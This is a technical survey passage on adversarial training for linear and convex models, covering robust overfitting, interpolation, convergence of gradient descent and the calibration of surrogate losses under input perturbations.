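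The stricter definition reverses the result in the problem above. Training against a Euclidean attack of radius $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$, with perturbations restricted to directions orthogonal to the signal, replaces $\gamma$ with $\gamma-\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$ in the solution and leaves $r/2$ unchanged. This increases the share of the weight on the signal. Once $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$ exceeds $\gamma$, training finds $\theta^*$.

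### How the effect fades with more data

More examples make it harder to separate the classes using noise, so $\gamma$ shrinks. The approximation $\sigma\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$ becomes less accurate as $n$ approaches $d$, and even at $n=50$ the high-dimensional limit is 4.36 rather than 4.47. Using the limiting values, the robust errors at a radius of 4.5 are:

| Training examples | Standard training | Adversarial training |
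|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 41% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 30% |
| 200 | almost 0% | 13% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 1.5% |

The difference is largest at about 35 examples. With fewer, standard training also learns the signal poorly, as Clarysse and colleagues observe in their simulations with $d=10{,}000$.

Once noise alone can no longer separate the training data, which typically happens at about $n=2d$, both methods return $\theta^*$ exactly. Adversarial training therefore catches up with standard training in this model but never overtakes it. In the experiments on images with masks, motion blur or altered lighting, it overtakes standard training by the time the training set reaches about 50 bird photographs for blur and 200 for lighting. The linear theorem explains the harm in small samples but not this later benefit.

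In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) derive exact limits for adversarially trained linear classifiers when the inputs contain several types of features. They find that this variety is crucial to how well adversarial training performs with plenty of data, and that defending the non-robust features helps. These results suggest that the problem of Clarysse and colleagues is missing other useful features. The only useful one is under attack, so a classifier that relies on it less has no useful alternative.

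### How much depends on the choice of classifier

The theorem concerns a classifier that fits every training example, but adversarial training can raise the robust error without a perfect fit. If we maximise the average margin after the attack instead of the smallest, again over unit vectors, the solution has the same form, with $\gamma$ replaced by the length of the label-weighted mean of the noise. That length is about $\sigma\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$ at every sample size, so adversarial training still raises the robust error when there are too many examples to fit using noise.

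The Euclidean norm matters more. Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training also raises robust error when the sum of absolute weights, $\|\theta\|_1$, is fixed instead. They concede that this norm favours sparse solutions such as $\theta^*$, but expect the shifted data to produce the wrong sparse solution.

In the 50-point example this doesn't happen at a radius of 4.5. If $\|\theta\|_1=1$, the average training margin after the attack is at most the larger of 1.5, from the signal, and about 0.5, the largest coordinate of the label-weighted mean noise. The smallest margin can't exceed the average, so no classifier has a smallest margin above the 1.5 that $\theta^*$ achieves. The conjecture can hold only at training radii above about 5.5.

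Clarysse and colleagues also suspect, but do not test, that the usual remedies for the accuracy trade-off, including robust self-training, may fail against directed attacks because every relevant feature is vulnerable. In their linear problem, however, self-training should work. The standard classifier in the example makes practically no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, so it would label several thousand new ones correctly. Adversarial training on all of them could not use noise to separate so many examples, and would return $\theta^*$. Self-training would be less reliable with a weaker signal or fewer labels, because the standard classifier would then mislabel some inputs.

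## Choosing among many solutions: the optimisation that convexity does not remove

Clarysse and colleagues proved their result for the robust max-margin classifier, but many other linear classifiers also fit their training data perfectly under attack. Convexity doesn't determine which of these equally good classifiers training finds. The choice can depend on the regulariser, the starting point, the step size or the stopping time, so part of the optimisation confound remains.

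Suppose the only training input is $(1,1)$, its target is 1, and a maximum-norm adversary has radius $\epsilon<1$. The robust loss is $(|1-\theta_1-\theta_2|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_1)^2$, and every vector $(a,1-a)$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 minimises it. If the true parameter is $\theta^*=(1,0)$ and each coordinate of an input is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the standard risk of $(a,1-a)$ is $2(1-a)^2$. Solutions with the same training loss can therefore have any standard risk from 0 to 2.

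Ordinary least squares has the same problem when $d>n$. Gradient descent returns the interpolator closest to its starting point, because its steps never change the part of $\theta$ perpendicular to the training inputs. If it starts from zero, it returns the minimum-norm interpolator.

### Noiseless regression in which a perfect fit is less robust

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that interpolation can increase the robust risk even when the targets contain no noise, although it does not harm the standard risk. The inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, $\theta^*$ has length 1, and $y=x^\top\theta^*$ exactly. At test time, the adversary may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$, but only at right angles to $\theta^*$, so the perturbations are consistent.

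Donhauser and colleagues compare the minimum-norm interpolator with ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the mean squared error and therefore doesn't fit the targets exactly. Both methods train on unperturbed inputs, so the comparison is about the robustness of ordinary training. They avoid adversarial training here because consistent perturbations would reveal the direction of $\theta^*$, and the learner could then recover $\theta^*$ exactly.

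Let $p$ be the squared error along $\theta^*$, and let $q$ be the squared length of the part of $\theta$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The standard risk is $p+q$. The adversary can shift a prediction only through the perpendicular part, by up to $\epsilon\sqrt q$, which gives

$$R_{\text{rob}}=p+(1+\epsilon^2)\,q+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\epsilon\sqrt{q\,(p+q)}.$$

The standard risk weights the two errors equally, whereas the robust risk puts more weight on the perpendicular one. A ridge penalty shrinks the whole estimate, which increases the error along $\theta^*$ and reduces the perpendicular error. At $d/n=4$, for example, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 3.5 increases $p$ from 0.56 to 0.77 and reduces $q$ from 0.19 to 0.05. This increases the standard risk but reduces the robust risk at $\epsilon=0.4$.

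Their limiting formulas give these values at the radius of 0.4 that they use in their plots:

| $d/n$ | Standard risk, interpolator | Standard risk, best ridge | Robust risk, interpolator | Robust risk, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

"Best ridge" means the ridge penalty with the lowest robust risk, which Donhauser and colleagues choose using the true distribution. Their simulations with $n=1000$ closely match the theory. Donhauser and colleagues find a gap with noisy targets too.

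The gap is real, but its size is easier to judge against a model that always predicts zero, which has a standard and a robust risk of 1. At $d/n=4$ the interpolator is already less robust than this model, and at $d/n=8$ the best ridge fit is hardly better than predicting zero. Above a ratio of about 10, no ridge fit is better. So at high ratios, regularisation improves robustness mostly by discarding what little the model has learned.

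### With noisy targets, every interpolator suffers

Donhauser and colleagues studied only one interpolator, so a better one might avoid the problem. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, rule this out when the targets are noisy. They assume a smooth true function on a $d$-dimensional cube and prove a lower bound on the worst-case robust risk of any method whose fitted function passes through all the training points.

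Without an adversary, interpolation need not slow learning. A function can follow the true curve almost everywhere and reach each noisy target through a very narrow spike. Hardly any test inputs land on a spike, so the standard risk stays low. But an adversary can move a test input onto any spike within reach, where the prediction includes that training point's noise. If several spikes are within reach, the adversary picks the one with the most noise.

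More data therefore makes this worse, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.001, and the true function is nearly constant over such distances. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary can cause the following average squared error in any interpolator:

| Training points | Average number within reach | Squared error from noise |
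|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | $0.2\,\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000 | 2 | $1.5\,\sigma^2$ |
| 10,000 | 20 | $4.9\,\sigma^2$ |

This argument applies only when there is noise, so it doesn't explain the noiseless result of Donhauser and colleagues. It also covers approximate fits, where the extra error largely disappears if the model is allowed to miss each target by more than most of the noise.

### When adversarial training returns the interpolator

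Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator when the perturbation radius is below a certain threshold, even though the loss penalises large coefficients. Donhauser and colleagues had earlier said that training against an ordinary Euclidean ball prevents a regression model from interpolating.

A sample of two examples shows why. Let the inputs be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ with targets 2 and 1, and let the adversary be Euclidean. The minimum-norm interpolator is $(2,1,0)$, with length $\sqrt5$. Now lower the first coefficient by a small amount $t$. The first residual grows from 0 to $t$. The length of $\theta$ falls by about $2t/\sqrt5$, which reduces the adversary's effect by $\epsilon$ times that amount on both examples. The change in the robust loss is therefore proportional to

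$$t-2\epsilon\,\frac{2t}{\sqrt5}=t\left(1-\frac{4\epsilon}{\sqrt5}\right).$$

This is positive for any radius below $\sqrt5/4\approx0.56$, so missing the target does not lower the objective. In ridge regression, by contrast, a miss of $t$ adds only $t^2$ to the squared error, while the penalty falls in proportion to $t$. For small enough $t$ the drop in the penalty is always larger than the added error, so ridge regression reaches the interpolator only in the limit $\lambda\to0$.

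In general, let $\alpha_i$ be the rate at which the norm of the interpolator grows with target $i$. Missing that target by $t$ saves $\epsilon|\alpha_i|t$ on each of $n$ examples, so the interpolator remains optimal exactly when

$$\epsilon\le\frac{1}{n\max_i|\alpha_i|}.$$

The same formula holds for other norms, with the dual norm measuring the size of $\theta$. Training against a maximum-norm adversary therefore gives the interpolator with the smallest $\|\theta\|_1$. If several interpolators tie for the smallest norm, as with the input $(1,1)$, adversarial training doesn't favour any of them.

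In the two-example problem, a radius of 0.65 gives a fit of about $(1.67,1,0)$, which misses the larger target but still fits the smaller one. The zero vector becomes optimal at $\sqrt5/3\approx0.75$. Ribeiro and colleagues find the abrupt change in simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, where the training error drops to zero at the predicted radius.

The threshold also extends the regression result of Donhauser and colleagues to adversarial training. For their Gaussian inputs, it is about $\sqrt{d/n-1}$ divided by the largest absolute value among $n$ standard normal draws, which is around 3.4 for $n=1000$. At $d/n=4$ the threshold is about 0.51, so adversarial training at a radius of 0.4 would return the same interpolator as ordinary training, with a robust risk of 1.02.

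With $d/n$ fixed, the threshold falls slowly as $n$ grows, because one extreme target is enough to prevent a perfect fit. This is consistent with the limiting case of Javanmard and colleagues at $n/d=0.5$, where adversarial training fitted most but not all targets exactly.

### Above the threshold

At larger radii, adversarial training behaves more like ridge regression or the Lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an exact match when the targets are positive, each feature averages zero over the sample, and the coefficients are small enough that every residual $y_i-x_i^\top\theta$ stays non-negative. The residuals then have the same average as the targets, $\bar y$, whatever $\theta$ is. The robust loss becomes

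$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-x_i^\top\theta)^2+2\epsilon\,\bar y\,\|\theta\|_*+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the norm alone. For some $\lambda$, its minimiser is a Lasso solution if the adversary is maximum-norm and a ridge solution if the adversary is Euclidean. This helps to explain why the coefficient paths on the diabetes data, whose targets are positive, looked almost identical. Without those conditions the match is only approximate, and requires inputs that are distributed symmetrically around zero.

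The radius is easier to set than a Lasso penalty. The usual Lasso guarantee requires a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which is rarely known. For maximum-norm adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable bound on prediction error at the training inputs, using a radius of order $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ that does not depend on the noise level. With enough data, this radius is above the interpolation threshold, so the bound applies to a model that does not fit the noisy training outputs exactly.

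In an experiment predicting a trait of wheat plants from 1,000 genetic features, maximum-norm adversarial training with a tuned radius clearly outperformed the corresponding interpolator. The difference faded as the number of features grew. In the same study's simulations, the best training radius sometimes differed from the test-time attack radius.

### Robust classifiers that fit too well

A classifier needs only the correct sign on each example, so adversarial training can fit every perturbed training point. For classification, Donhauser and colleagues do use adversarial training, minimising the robust logistic loss plus a ridge penalty with weight $\lambda$. They set $n=1000$, $d=8000$ and $\theta^*=(1,0,\dots,0)$, so each label is the sign of the first coordinate, and use a maximum-norm perturbation radius of 0.1. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the solution approaches the robust max-margin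 direction.

Once the penalty is small enough for a perfect robust fit, reducing it much further raises both the standard and the robust error. Stopping gradient descent early helps in a similar way to keeping the penalty. This is robust overfitting, which is better known from neural networks but occurs here in a linear model with correct labels.

Mislabelling by the adversary is not the main cause of the overfitting. About 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the true boundary, so the adversary can push them across it and effectively mislabel them. But when Donhauser and colleagues repeat the experiment with an adversary who can't change the first coordinate, and so can't push inputs across the boundary, the robust errors are similar and the overfitting remains.

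They conjecture that a larger penalty gives sparser weights, and support this with simulations. For example, when the penalty is very heavy, all margins are close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, so training maximises the average margin after the attack. With the second adversary, the weights are then proportional to the label-weighted sample mean after every coordinate except the first is moved towards zero by 0.1, stopping at zero. The first coordinate of that mean is about 0.80. The other 7,999 are noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, so only about 12 of them remain nonzero. The standard error is then about 1.7%.

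The max-margin rule instead maximises the smallest margin. For $\theta^*$ the average margin is 0.80, but the smallest among 1,000 examples is about 0.001, because some input always lies very close to the boundary. Spreading weight over thousands of noise coordinates can increase that smallest margin, but it makes the classifier worse.

Flipping some training labels can lower the robust error of the unregularised classifier, because it makes a perfect robust fit impossible. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend this, and a well-chosen ridge penalty still does better. Avoiding the max-margin rule doesn't always help either, as the problem of Clarysse and colleagues showed.

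### Where gradient descent goes, and how slowly

On separable data the logistic loss has no minimiser, because lengthening a weight vector that separates the data always reduces the loss, so only the direction of the weights can converge. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) prove that gradient descent on the robust logistic loss converges to the robust max-margin direction for any constant step size, provided some linear classifier separates the perturbed data. They report that Li and colleagues had shown this in 2020 only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt d$.

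Convergence is extremely slow. After $t$ steps, the distance from the limiting direction is at most of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and Feng and Paudice give a dataset that attains this rate. It has two positive examples, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the perturbation radius is ¼ in the maximum norm. The robust max-margin direction is $(1,0)$, whereas standard training converges to a direction 27 degrees away.

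The second weight should become negligible relative to the first, but the second example keeps increasing it. The first weight grows roughly like $4\ln t$ and the second like $4\ln\ln t$. Judging by their ratio, the direction is still off by about 0.19, or 11 degrees, after a million steps, and about 0.12 after a trillion. A theorem about the max-margin classifier may therefore describe a point that no training run gets close to.

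Feng and Paudice construct a robust problem where the loss rises infinitely often, whereas in standard logistic regression with a large constant step size, the loss may oscillate at first but eventually falls at every step. They also show that for any number of steps $T$ above a minimum that depends on the radius, there is a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size.

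The dataset has one example, with a first coordinate of 2 and $16T^4$ other coordinates smaller than the radius. The best weight on each small coordinate is zero, but gradient descent with a fixed step keeps overshooting zero, and the absolute values of these small errors add up under the attack. This is an extreme case, with 1.6 billion coordinates for $T=100$. On any fixed separable dataset, the loss converges to zero at a rate of $1/t$ up to logarithmic factors. The max-margin direction is the solution of a separate convex problem, so one can compute it without following gradient descent.

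### Stochastic gradient descent and its own ridge penalty

Large datasets usually require stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at a time. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses a version that draws a fresh example at every step, so it never overfits a fixed sample.

For ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the parameters steadily closer to $\theta^*$, where every example has zero gradient. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the adversarial risk. A plausible reason is that the adversary leaves a residual of at least $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$ on every example. So unless the minimiser is zero, a step on a single example still moves the parameters away from it, and these steps cancel only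 on average.

The average gradient shows what the algorithm is doing. Differentiating the formula for the robust risk under a Euclidean attack gives

$$\nabla R_{\text{rob}}=\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac{\epsilon\|\theta\|_2}{\sqrt{R_{\text{std}}}}\right)\nabla R_{\text{std}}+2\left(\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{R_{\text{std}}}}{\|\theta\|_2}+\epsilon^2\right)\theta.$$

The first term is an ordinary least-squares step with a changed learning rate, and the second is the gradient of a ridge penalty. Both depend on the ratio $\|\theta\|_2/\sqrt{R_{\text{std}}}$, which changes during training. Sabelli proves that when this ratio converges, the algorithm ends at the solution of a ridge regression, and the limiting ratio determines the penalty. Earlier results for linear regression are the special case where the learning rate shrinks to zero. In general, the learning rate can therefore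 affect the final amount of regularisation as well as the speed of training.

### Retraining against a fixed attack

In some descriptions of adversarial training, the attacker finds the worst perturbations for the current model, the learner retrains on the perturbed data, and the two steps repeat. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that this procedure may never converge, even for a linear classifier with a convex loss and a ridge penalty.

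Suppose a feature has mean $y$ and the attacker's maximum-norm radius is 1.2. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts its mean for the positive class from 1 to $-0.2$, and retraining makes the weight negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 2.2, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues show that the same reversal affects every feature whose mean is no larger than the radius. If there are enough such features and the ridge penalty is strong enough, the classifier keeps relying on them and its weights never converge.

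A stable solution exists in which the attacker shifts each of these features by exactly its mean. The features then carry no information, so the best weight on them is zero, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Balcan and colleagues prove that every such equilibrium has the same classifier, and that minimising the closed-form robust loss directly also gives these features zero weight.

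In their simulation with 10,000 training examples, the alternating method produced a classifier with perfect standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Someone who saw only those figures might blame a conflict between accuracy and robustness, when in fact the method had failed to minimise the robust loss.

The failure comes from retraining fully against perturbations computed for the previous model. A single gradient step against the current worst perturbation is also a gradient step on the closed-form loss. If that loss is convex, these steps converge as long as the step size shrinks suitably. The number of training steps between attacks therefore matters even in a convex problem.

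### How much a single example can change the outcome

Stopping early also limits how strongly the result depends on any one training example. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent on datasets that differ in one example. If the final models always have similar losses, the average gap between training and test loss must be small.

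For a smooth convex loss and small steps, a gradient step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. The robust loss has kinks where the worst perturbation changes, so two nearby models can get different gradients from the same example. Let $G$ bound the size of the gradients, and let $K$ bound how fast a gradient changes as the input moves. Xiao and colleagues show that the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

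$$G\left(2K\epsilon+\frac{2G}{n}\right)\sum_t s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the size of step $t$. The second term in the brackets shrinks with more data, but the first doesn't. With $G=K=1$, $n=50{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.03$ and step sizes that add up to 10, the first term contributes 0.6 and the second 0.0004.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that long training does harm. Their lower bound is on the distance between the two parameter vectors, and it also grows with the radius $\epsilon$ and the number of steps $T$, in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt T$.

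A ridge penalty and an exact solver remove the term that doesn't shrink. Suppose the penalty is $\tfrac\gamma2\|\theta\|_2^2$, and let $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta'$ be the exact minimisers for the two datasets. Each objective rises by at least $\tfrac\gamma2\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta'\|_2^2$ between its own minimiser and the other one. Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except the losses on the two examples that differ, which leaves

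$$\gamma\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta'\|_2^2\le\frac{2G}{n}\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta'\|_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta'\|_2\le\frac{2G}{\gamma n}.$$

The kinks don't matter here, because the argument compares the minimisers and not the paths that lead to them.

### When convexity is enough

A convex study avoids the optimisation confound if its objective has a unique minimiser, it evaluates the worst perturbation exactly, and its solver runs to convergence. The spline simulations of Raghunathan and colleagues can meet all three conditions. When they do, any harm they show comes from the objective, including its chosen penalty, because a different algorithm run to convergence would reach the same curve.

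Convergence needs checking when the penalty is tiny. With a ridge penalty $\tfrac\gamma2\|\theta\|_2^2$, a training loss within $g$ of the minimum guarantees only that the parameters are within $\sqrt{2g/\gamma}$ of the solution. For $g=10^{-8}$ and $\gamma=10^{-6}$, that distance is 0.14, so two solvers can reach losses that match to seven decimal places and still return noticeably different models.

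The studies of minimum-norm regression and max-margin classification are only partly free of the optimisation confound. Their estimators are unique and exact, but the training loss alone doesn't determine them. Raghunathan and colleagues' linear example shows how much this matters, because correct extra data stopped causing harm when they replaced the Euclidean norm with a distance weighted by $\Sigma$. Clarysse and colleagues' theorem applies to the limit of gradient descent, so a run that stops earlier needs its own analysis.

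## When a convex loss misrepresents robust classification error

In classification, adversarial training with a convex loss minimises a surrogate, such as the logistic loss, instead of the share of mistakes under attack. Even if the solver finds the surrogate's unique minimiser, another classifier may make fewer mistakes under attack. Adversarial training can then look harmful when the choice of loss is the cause.

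### A useless exact solution

Suppose the input $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label equals $x$ 60% of the time. The adversary can move $x$ by up to 0.5, which isn't enough to change its sign. Predicting the sign of $x$ is therefore the best rule with or without an attack, and the rule's standard and robust errors are both 40%.

With unlimited data, ordinary logistic regression on $\theta x$ gives $\theta=\ln1.5\approx0.41$, which is this rule. Adversarial training gives $\theta=0$, which can't tell the classes apart. For positive $\theta$, the attack lowers the margin from $\theta$ to $0.5\theta$ on the 60% of examples whose labels agree with $x$, and from $-\theta$ to $-1.5\theta$ on the rest. The average margin is then

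$$0.6\times0.5\,\theta-0.4\times1.5\,\theta=-0.3\,\theta.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average margin. If the loss also decreases in the margin, no positive $\theta$ gives a lower average loss than $\theta=0$, and a similar calculation rules out negative $\theta$. Adding an intercept doesn't change this, because its average contribution to the margin is zero.

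Adversarial training therefore raises the robust error here, although the data are unlimited, the solver is exact and a linear classifier is accurate and robust. The convex loss keeps growing as the attack pushes the mislabelled examples further to the wrong side, even though robust error counts each of these unavoidable mistakes only once. Training finds the right rule only if more than 75% of labels agree with $x$.

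### Calibration and the non-calibration theorem

A surrogate loss is consistent if the target error approaches its minimum whenever the surrogate risk approaches its own. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, for any probability $p$ that the label there is $+1$. It is easier to check because it involves only the expected loss at that input. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved in 2006 that, without an adversary or any restriction on the model, a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. The logistic, hinge and squared losses all meet this condition.

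Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that with an adversary, no convex loss $\phi$ of the margin is calibrated for robust error over linear classifiers with $\|\theta\|_2=1$. They consider inputs of length at most 1 and a Euclidean adversary who can shift the prediction $a=x^\top\theta$ by up to $\epsilon$, so a prediction with $|a|\le\epsilon$ counts as a mistake whichever label occurs.

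The proof looks at an input whose two labels are equally likely. The expected surrogate loss there is $\tfrac12\big(\phi(a)+\phi(-a)\big)$, which is convex and symmetric around zero, so it is smallest at $a=0$. But $a=0$ lies inside the band that the adversary can exploit. With the logistic loss and $\epsilon=0.5$:

| Prediction $a$ | Expected logistic loss | Expected robust error |
|---|---|---|
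| 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.713 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.813 | 50% |

Training on the worst-case loss doesn't remove the problem. The closed-form attack on a linear model replaces $\phi(a)$ with $\phi(a-\epsilon)$, and the sum $\phi(a-\epsilon)+\phi(-a-\epsilon)$ is still convex and symmetric. In the example, the expected worst-case loss is 0.974 at $a=0$ and 1.088 at $a=1$.

### Other model classes

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extend the result to generalised linear models and to neural networks with one hidden layer. They also cover losses that already contain the worst-case perturbation, as adversarial training does. Let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest outputs that the adversary can produce near an input with equally likely labels. For a convex, non-increasing loss,

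$$\tfrac12\big(\phi(m)+\phi(-M)\big)\ge\phi\!\left(\frac{m-M}2\right)\ge\phi(0).$$

A model that outputs zero everywhere attains this lower bound but has a robust error of 100%, whereas a model whose output keeps one sign near the input has a robust error of 50%.

These papers use different definitions. In the original 2020 version, Bao and colleagues compared a model's surrogate loss at an input with the lowest value over all models and all inputs, whereas the standard definition keeps the input fixed. They adopt the standard definition in their corrigendum, and the theorem still holds. Their target loss counts any margin of at most $\epsilon$ as a mistake, which equals robust error only for linear models of length 1. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues use robust error itself, but require uniform calibration, where a single tolerance must work for every input and every $p$.

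*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) lets the tolerance depend on the input and on $p$. This condition is easier to satisfy, so proving that convex losses still fail it is a stronger negative result. The proof covers most common model classes, including the class of all measurable functions.

### Less label noise

The proof relies on inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. Bao and colleagues show that a convex loss can be calibrated when $|2p-1|\ge\xi$ at every input, for some $\xi>0$. For linear models whose weight vector has length 1, the hinge loss $\max(0,1-a)$ is then calibrated however small $\xi$ is. Its expected value is linear between $-1$ and 1, equal to $1-(2p-1)a$, so its minimum is at the largest prediction possible for that input.

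The expected logistic loss is smallest at $a=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the more likely label. This minimiser is safe only if it exceeds $\epsilon$, which requires $\xi>\tanh(\epsilon/2)$. At $\epsilon=0.5$, $p$ must be above 62%. With the worst-case logistic loss, the condition becomes $\frac{p}{1-p}>1+\tanh\epsilon$, which lowers the threshold to 59%.

These guarantees depend on the fixed length of $\theta$. In the two-point problem, the more likely label has a probability of 60%, which is high enough for the guarantees to cover the hinge loss and the worst-case logistic loss. Yet adversarial training with either loss returns $\theta=0$ if the length is free. Fixing the length leaves only $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$, and training with either loss then returns the right one.

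### Non-convex losses

When the labels are equally likely, a calibrated loss must have a higher expected value for predictions near zero than for confident ones. The shifted sigmoid $1/(1+e^{a-\beta})$ does this for any $\beta>0$. With $\beta=1$, its expected value when the labels are equally likely is 0.731 at $a=0$ and 0.690 at $a=1$. But it isn't convex, so using it reintroduces the optimisation confound.

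Bao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two Gaussian clusters in which they flip the labels of some positive points near the boundary. When the adversary can move each point by up to 0.1, it can push 1.2% of points across the decision boundary learned with a shifted ramp loss, a clipped and therefore non-convex version of the hinge loss. With the hinge loss, it can push 10.4% across, although the hinge classifier makes fewer mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

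Their other experiments give less clear evidence. The logistic loss also failed to reach the best robust error on clusters without flipped labels, where its exact minimiser is the best robust classifier. A lack of calibration can't explain that failure, but gradient descent may not have converged. On six of nine pairs of MNIST digits, the ramp loss had a lower robust error than the hinge loss, usually by a small margin. The sigmoid loss, which is also calibrated, did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine.

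Calibration also doesn't guarantee consistency. Bao and colleagues first claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues found a counterexample. A linear model can't choose its prediction at each input separately, so lowering the loss at one input may raise it at another. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues prove that no continuous margin loss, convex or not, is consistent on every distribution for linear models whose weight vector has length 1.

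In one of their examples, inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the adversary can move each input by up to 0.707. Labels are $+1$ in the right half and $-1$ in the lower left quarter. In the upper left quarter they are $-1$ with probability ¾. The best robust classifier points at 45 degrees and has a robust error of 50.0%. The noisy labels don't affect this error, because the adversary can flip the classifier's predictions everywhere except in the upper right and lower left quarters. The convex losses (hinge and logistic) and the calibrated ones (ramp and sigmoid) all give a direction of about 8 degrees, and the robust error is about 52.6% for each loss with a reported value, so replacing a convex loss with a calibrated one didn't help here.

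### Where consistency fails over all functions

If the learner may use any function, the failures are rarer. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that no convex margin loss is consistent for every distribution. The standard counterexample spreads both classes evenly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$. A function that equals a tiny positive number everywhere except at the centre, where it equals a tiny negative number, has a surrogate risk close to the minimum. But the adversary can reach both signs from every input, so the function's robust error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier.

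Real data hardly look like this. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that when inputs have a probability density, the usual convex losses are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Essential uniqueness means that, under some optimal attack, the inputs for which the two classes are equally likely have total probability zero.

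*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that if the label probabilities stay at least $\alpha$ away from ½ after an optimal attack, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. For the logistic loss, the constant is about 20 at $\alpha=0.25$ and about 520 at $\alpha=0.05$. The paper also gives a bound for two overlapping one-dimensional Gaussian clusters, where no such $\alpha$ exists. This bound weakens as $\epsilon$ approaches half the distance between the centres and fails once the adversary can make the clusters coincide.

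These results don't transfer directly to linear models. According to *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021), a loss can be consistent over all functions but not over a restricted class, or vice versa. The two-point problem is an example of the first case. A step function that equals 0.41 for positive inputs and $-0.41$ for negative ones has a lower worst-case logistic risk than $\theta=0$, but it isn't linear.

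*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) studies bounds that hold for a given model class and every distribution. It finds that worst-case versions of convex losses have no useful bound of this kind for any class that contains the zero function and can robustly assign either label to at least one input. Symmetric losses such as the unshifted sigmoid have none either. This does not contradict Frank's bounds, because those depend on the distribution.

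### Which convex studies this affects

Regression with squared loss is unaffected because the squared error is itself the quantity of interest, so the spline and linear regression results need no correction. Using squared loss to train a classifier, however, makes it a surrogate for the classification error.

Classification is largely safe if some model in the class can drive the worst-case surrogate risk to zero. Every input that a classifier gets wrong under attack has a worst-case loss of at least $\phi(0)$, so

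$$\text{robust error}\le\frac{\text{worst-case surrogate risk}}{\phi(0)}.$$

For the logistic loss, $\phi(0)=0.693$, so a surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees a robust error below 1.5%. In the noiseless problem of Clarysse and colleagues, adversarial training with unlimited data would drive the surrogate risk to zero, and therefore the robust error too.

A limit on the length of $\theta$ can remove this protection. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues place positive examples on a vertical line segment at $x_1=0.109$ and negative ones on another at $x_1=-0.109$. The adversary has a radius of 0.1, so the classifier $(1,0)$ has zero robust error. But the positive segment extends upwards from the horizontal axis and the negative one downwards, so tilting the weights towards the second coordinate increases the average margin. With weights of length 1, minimising either the hinge or the logistic loss tilts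 the classifier by more than 75 degrees and gives a robust error between 7% and 8%. Longer weights in the direction $(1,0)$ would bring the worst-case logistic risk close to zero. However, the attack leaves a margin of only 0.009, so a risk of 0.01 requires a length of about 500, which a strong ridge penalty would rule out.

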